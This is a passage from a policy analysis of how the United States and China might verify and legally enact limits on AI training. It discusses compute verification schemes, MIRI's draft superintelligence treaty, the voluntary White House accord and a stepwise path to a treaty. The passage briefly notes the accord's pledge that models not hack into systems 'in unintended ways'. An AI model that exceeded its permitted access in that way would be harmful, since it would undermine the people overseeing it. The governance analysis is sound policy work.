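Many of these checks would also need a legislature's approval. Satellites can watch China without its consent, but an agreement between two presidents would not by itself let inspectors enter a private American data centre. The Chemical Weapons Convention shows what may be necessary. The Senate consented to the treaty in 1997, and the next year Congress passed a separate law letting international inspectors enter private chemical plants, with a warrant if the owner refused.

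### What the published plans assume

Harack and colleagues examined several kinds of AI agreement for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers could spread training across many small data centres and that training methods would improve quickly. They still concluded that states could verify rules on computation in data centres, not today but after about five years of serious effort.

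One proposed scheme would add purpose-built devices to data centres and send the records to a separate facility that both sides had inspected. Computers there would check for violations without showing either side the other's models or data. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that tools of this kind could make AI governance credible without making governments or companies reveal their secrets.

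This timetable is more optimistic than Ansari's partly because the scheme does not have to wait for new chips to replace old ones. It also assumes a level of spending that neither government has announced. For AI-enabled weapons, Harack and colleagues expect verification to remain limited even after five years, because armed forces will not let a rival examine the software in their drones. The promise about human involvement in military operations, which Bessent described after Shenzhen, is therefore among the hardest to check.

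The Oxford analysis sorts agreements by subject, not legal form. The same devices could support a treaty, an executive agreement or a joint statement, but installing them in private buildings in the United States would still require legal authority.

MIRI has published a complete draft agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a group of countries that would:

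- prohibit new training runs above 10^24 FLOP;
- approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP;
- move any group of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, into monitored facilities;
- prohibit research that could advance AI towards superintelligence.

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1 took roughly four times the computation the draft would allow, and 16 H100s cost only about $500,000 in 2025. The draft would also let countries sabotage or bomb another country's AI facilities as a last resort. Scher and colleagues accept that political support for such an agreement does not yet exist, but want a text ready if it appears.

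The draft has the form of a binding treaty, with numbered articles modelled on agreements about nuclear and chemical weapons. It would last indefinitely. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice but would have to surrender or disable its large AI clusters as it did so, a much stricter requirement than the withdrawal terms Trump used to leave the Paris Agreement.

Under US law, the draft would need at least an act of Congress, and senators would very likely demand an Article II treaty. They might object most to the amendment procedure. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, could change the agreement by consensus, so a president might expand American obligations without returning to the Senate. The ban on research would also face a constitutional challenge, because neither a treaty nor a statute can override the First Amendment's protection of speech.

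### Could company pledges replace a statute?

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of fixing any problems.

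The accord also covers the kind of accident that an incident channel would handle. It commits the companies to ensuring that their models do not hack into systems "in unintended ways," according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). If the companies succeeded, the United States would have fewer such accidents to explain to China.

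The accord does not limit how large a model the companies may train, and the auditors report to each company's own board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government does not appoint a common auditor and that the companies have not adopted a common testing method. The accord is not a law, so a company could leave whenever its promises became expensive.

Companies have not always kept such promises. Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from several of them in 2023. Baker and colleagues report that leading AI companies have sometimes fallen short of commitments to invest in safety, and that some have published safety frameworks with no real commitments. China would have little reason to restrain its companies in exchange for such pledges. American officials should be equally cautious about the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed through an industry alliance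 in December 2024.

Secrecy makes such pledges even less useful abroad, because a foreign government cannot count on restraints it is not allowed to read. In August 2026 the White House met the largest AI companies to clear up confusion about its rules for frontier models. The government did not publish those rules, Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

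The US government could give some pledges legal force without a new statute. It could write them into contracts, so that a company that skipped its audits would risk losing government business. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that deceive the public, which might cover a company that claimed to have passed an audit that never took place. These methods could support promises about testing or security, but they would not work well for a pause, because a company might accept losing a contract to gain a large lead.

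A voluntary pause would also expose companies to lawsuits alleging that they had agreed not to compete. Crowell & Moring say that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over an alleged plan to "pace" development. The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor some voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to coordinate pandemic medical supplies in 2020. Applying it to a halt in production would require a novel legal argument.

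A statute could bind companies that refuse to sign, impose penalties and survive a change of president. The accord says that as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would include risk management and outside evaluation. As Crowell & Moring describe it, the bill is about how companies manage risks, so a cap on training would need further legislation.

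### A path from a channel to a treaty

If the United States and China wanted to move gradually from the incident channel to a binding limit on training, they could take four steps, each giving officials experience and evidence for the next. Scher and colleagues describe a similar path, from a joint declaration through secure communications and advance notices to a formal agreement. They call it a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

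The governments would first settle who answers the informal channel and what counts as an incident. Companies would have to tell their governments about accidents quickly. Progress could stall if either side ignored a call or let a trade dispute interrupt the dialogue.

As a next step, each government would notify the other 30 days before a company began a training run above 10^26 FLOP, giving the company's name and the run's planned size and location. Washington would need a reporting order or a statute, and Beijing would need a similar rule. Each government could compare the notices with the models that companies later released. A powerful model from either country with no earlier notice would be a warning sign. This step could fail if a court blocked the reporting order, or if either government feared that naming a site would make it a target for spies.

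If the notices proved accurate for a year or two, the president could ask Congress to approve a congressional-executive agreement. It might cap training runs for two years at about the size of the largest so far. The joint resolution approving it could also impose the cap on American companies, set penalties and let inspectors into large data centres. The resolution would probably need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate.

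The two-year term would limit the damage from a badly chosen cap. If training methods kept improving at the rate MIRI cites, a training run at the cap would be about nine times as effective at the end of the term as at the start. Negotiators would then have to lower the cap or accept more capable models. The agreement could stall before it began if companies persuaded Congress that Chinese inspectors would steal their secrets, or if China refused to accept a cap while American chip controls remained in force.

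A treaty would come last, once inspectors had a record to show the Senate. It could last longer and bring in other countries, which would matter because Scher and colleagues estimate that the next closest country could catch up within a couple of years if only the United States and China stopped. The president would need 67 votes in a full Senate. Senators might reasonably ask why they should accept a permanent obligation if the temporary one was working, and the process could end without a treaty.

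A serious accident could also speed up the process, as the Cuban missile crisis did with the hotline. But much of the technology considered in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an earlier MIRI report, would take time to build even if leaders already strongly supported cooperation, as the report assumes. Work on verification would therefore have to begin during the informal stage.

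### Would weak first steps lock in weak terms?

Critics of a gradual approach can argue that a weak agreement makes a strong one less likely. Leaders can claim success after setting up a channel, and voters may lose interest. Companies may then invest assuming that governments will ask for nothing more. Meanwhile, more chips will reach more countries. Ansari warns that the few manufacturers that control the supply of chips may lose that control before the best verification tools are ready.

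SALT I gives this argument some support, because both countries kept adding warheads, which it did not limit. A cap on the size of training runs could similarly encourage companies to put their effort into better methods or work done after training. Companies would then have more to lose by the time governments agreed to limit those.

Other agreements grew much stronger, however. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer required no specific cuts in harmful chemicals. Two years later the Montreal Protocol required countries to halve their use of the main ones, and in 1990 its members agreed to phase them out. Industry had found substitutes, which made the stricter terms easier to accept. Parties to the 1992 UN climate convention have found it much harder to agree on binding cuts, so a weak first agreement does not determine whether stricter terms will follow.

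The risk also depends on what the first step contains. An incident channel is unlikely to block a better agreement, because it sets no limit that a company could defend as permission to continue. A loose cap could do more harm, because companies could treat it as a target and later demand compensation if governments lowered it. Negotiators could reduce that danger by making any cap expire after a short period, with no automatic renewal. If no new agreement followed, the cap would lapse, and both governments would have to decide openly whether to race.
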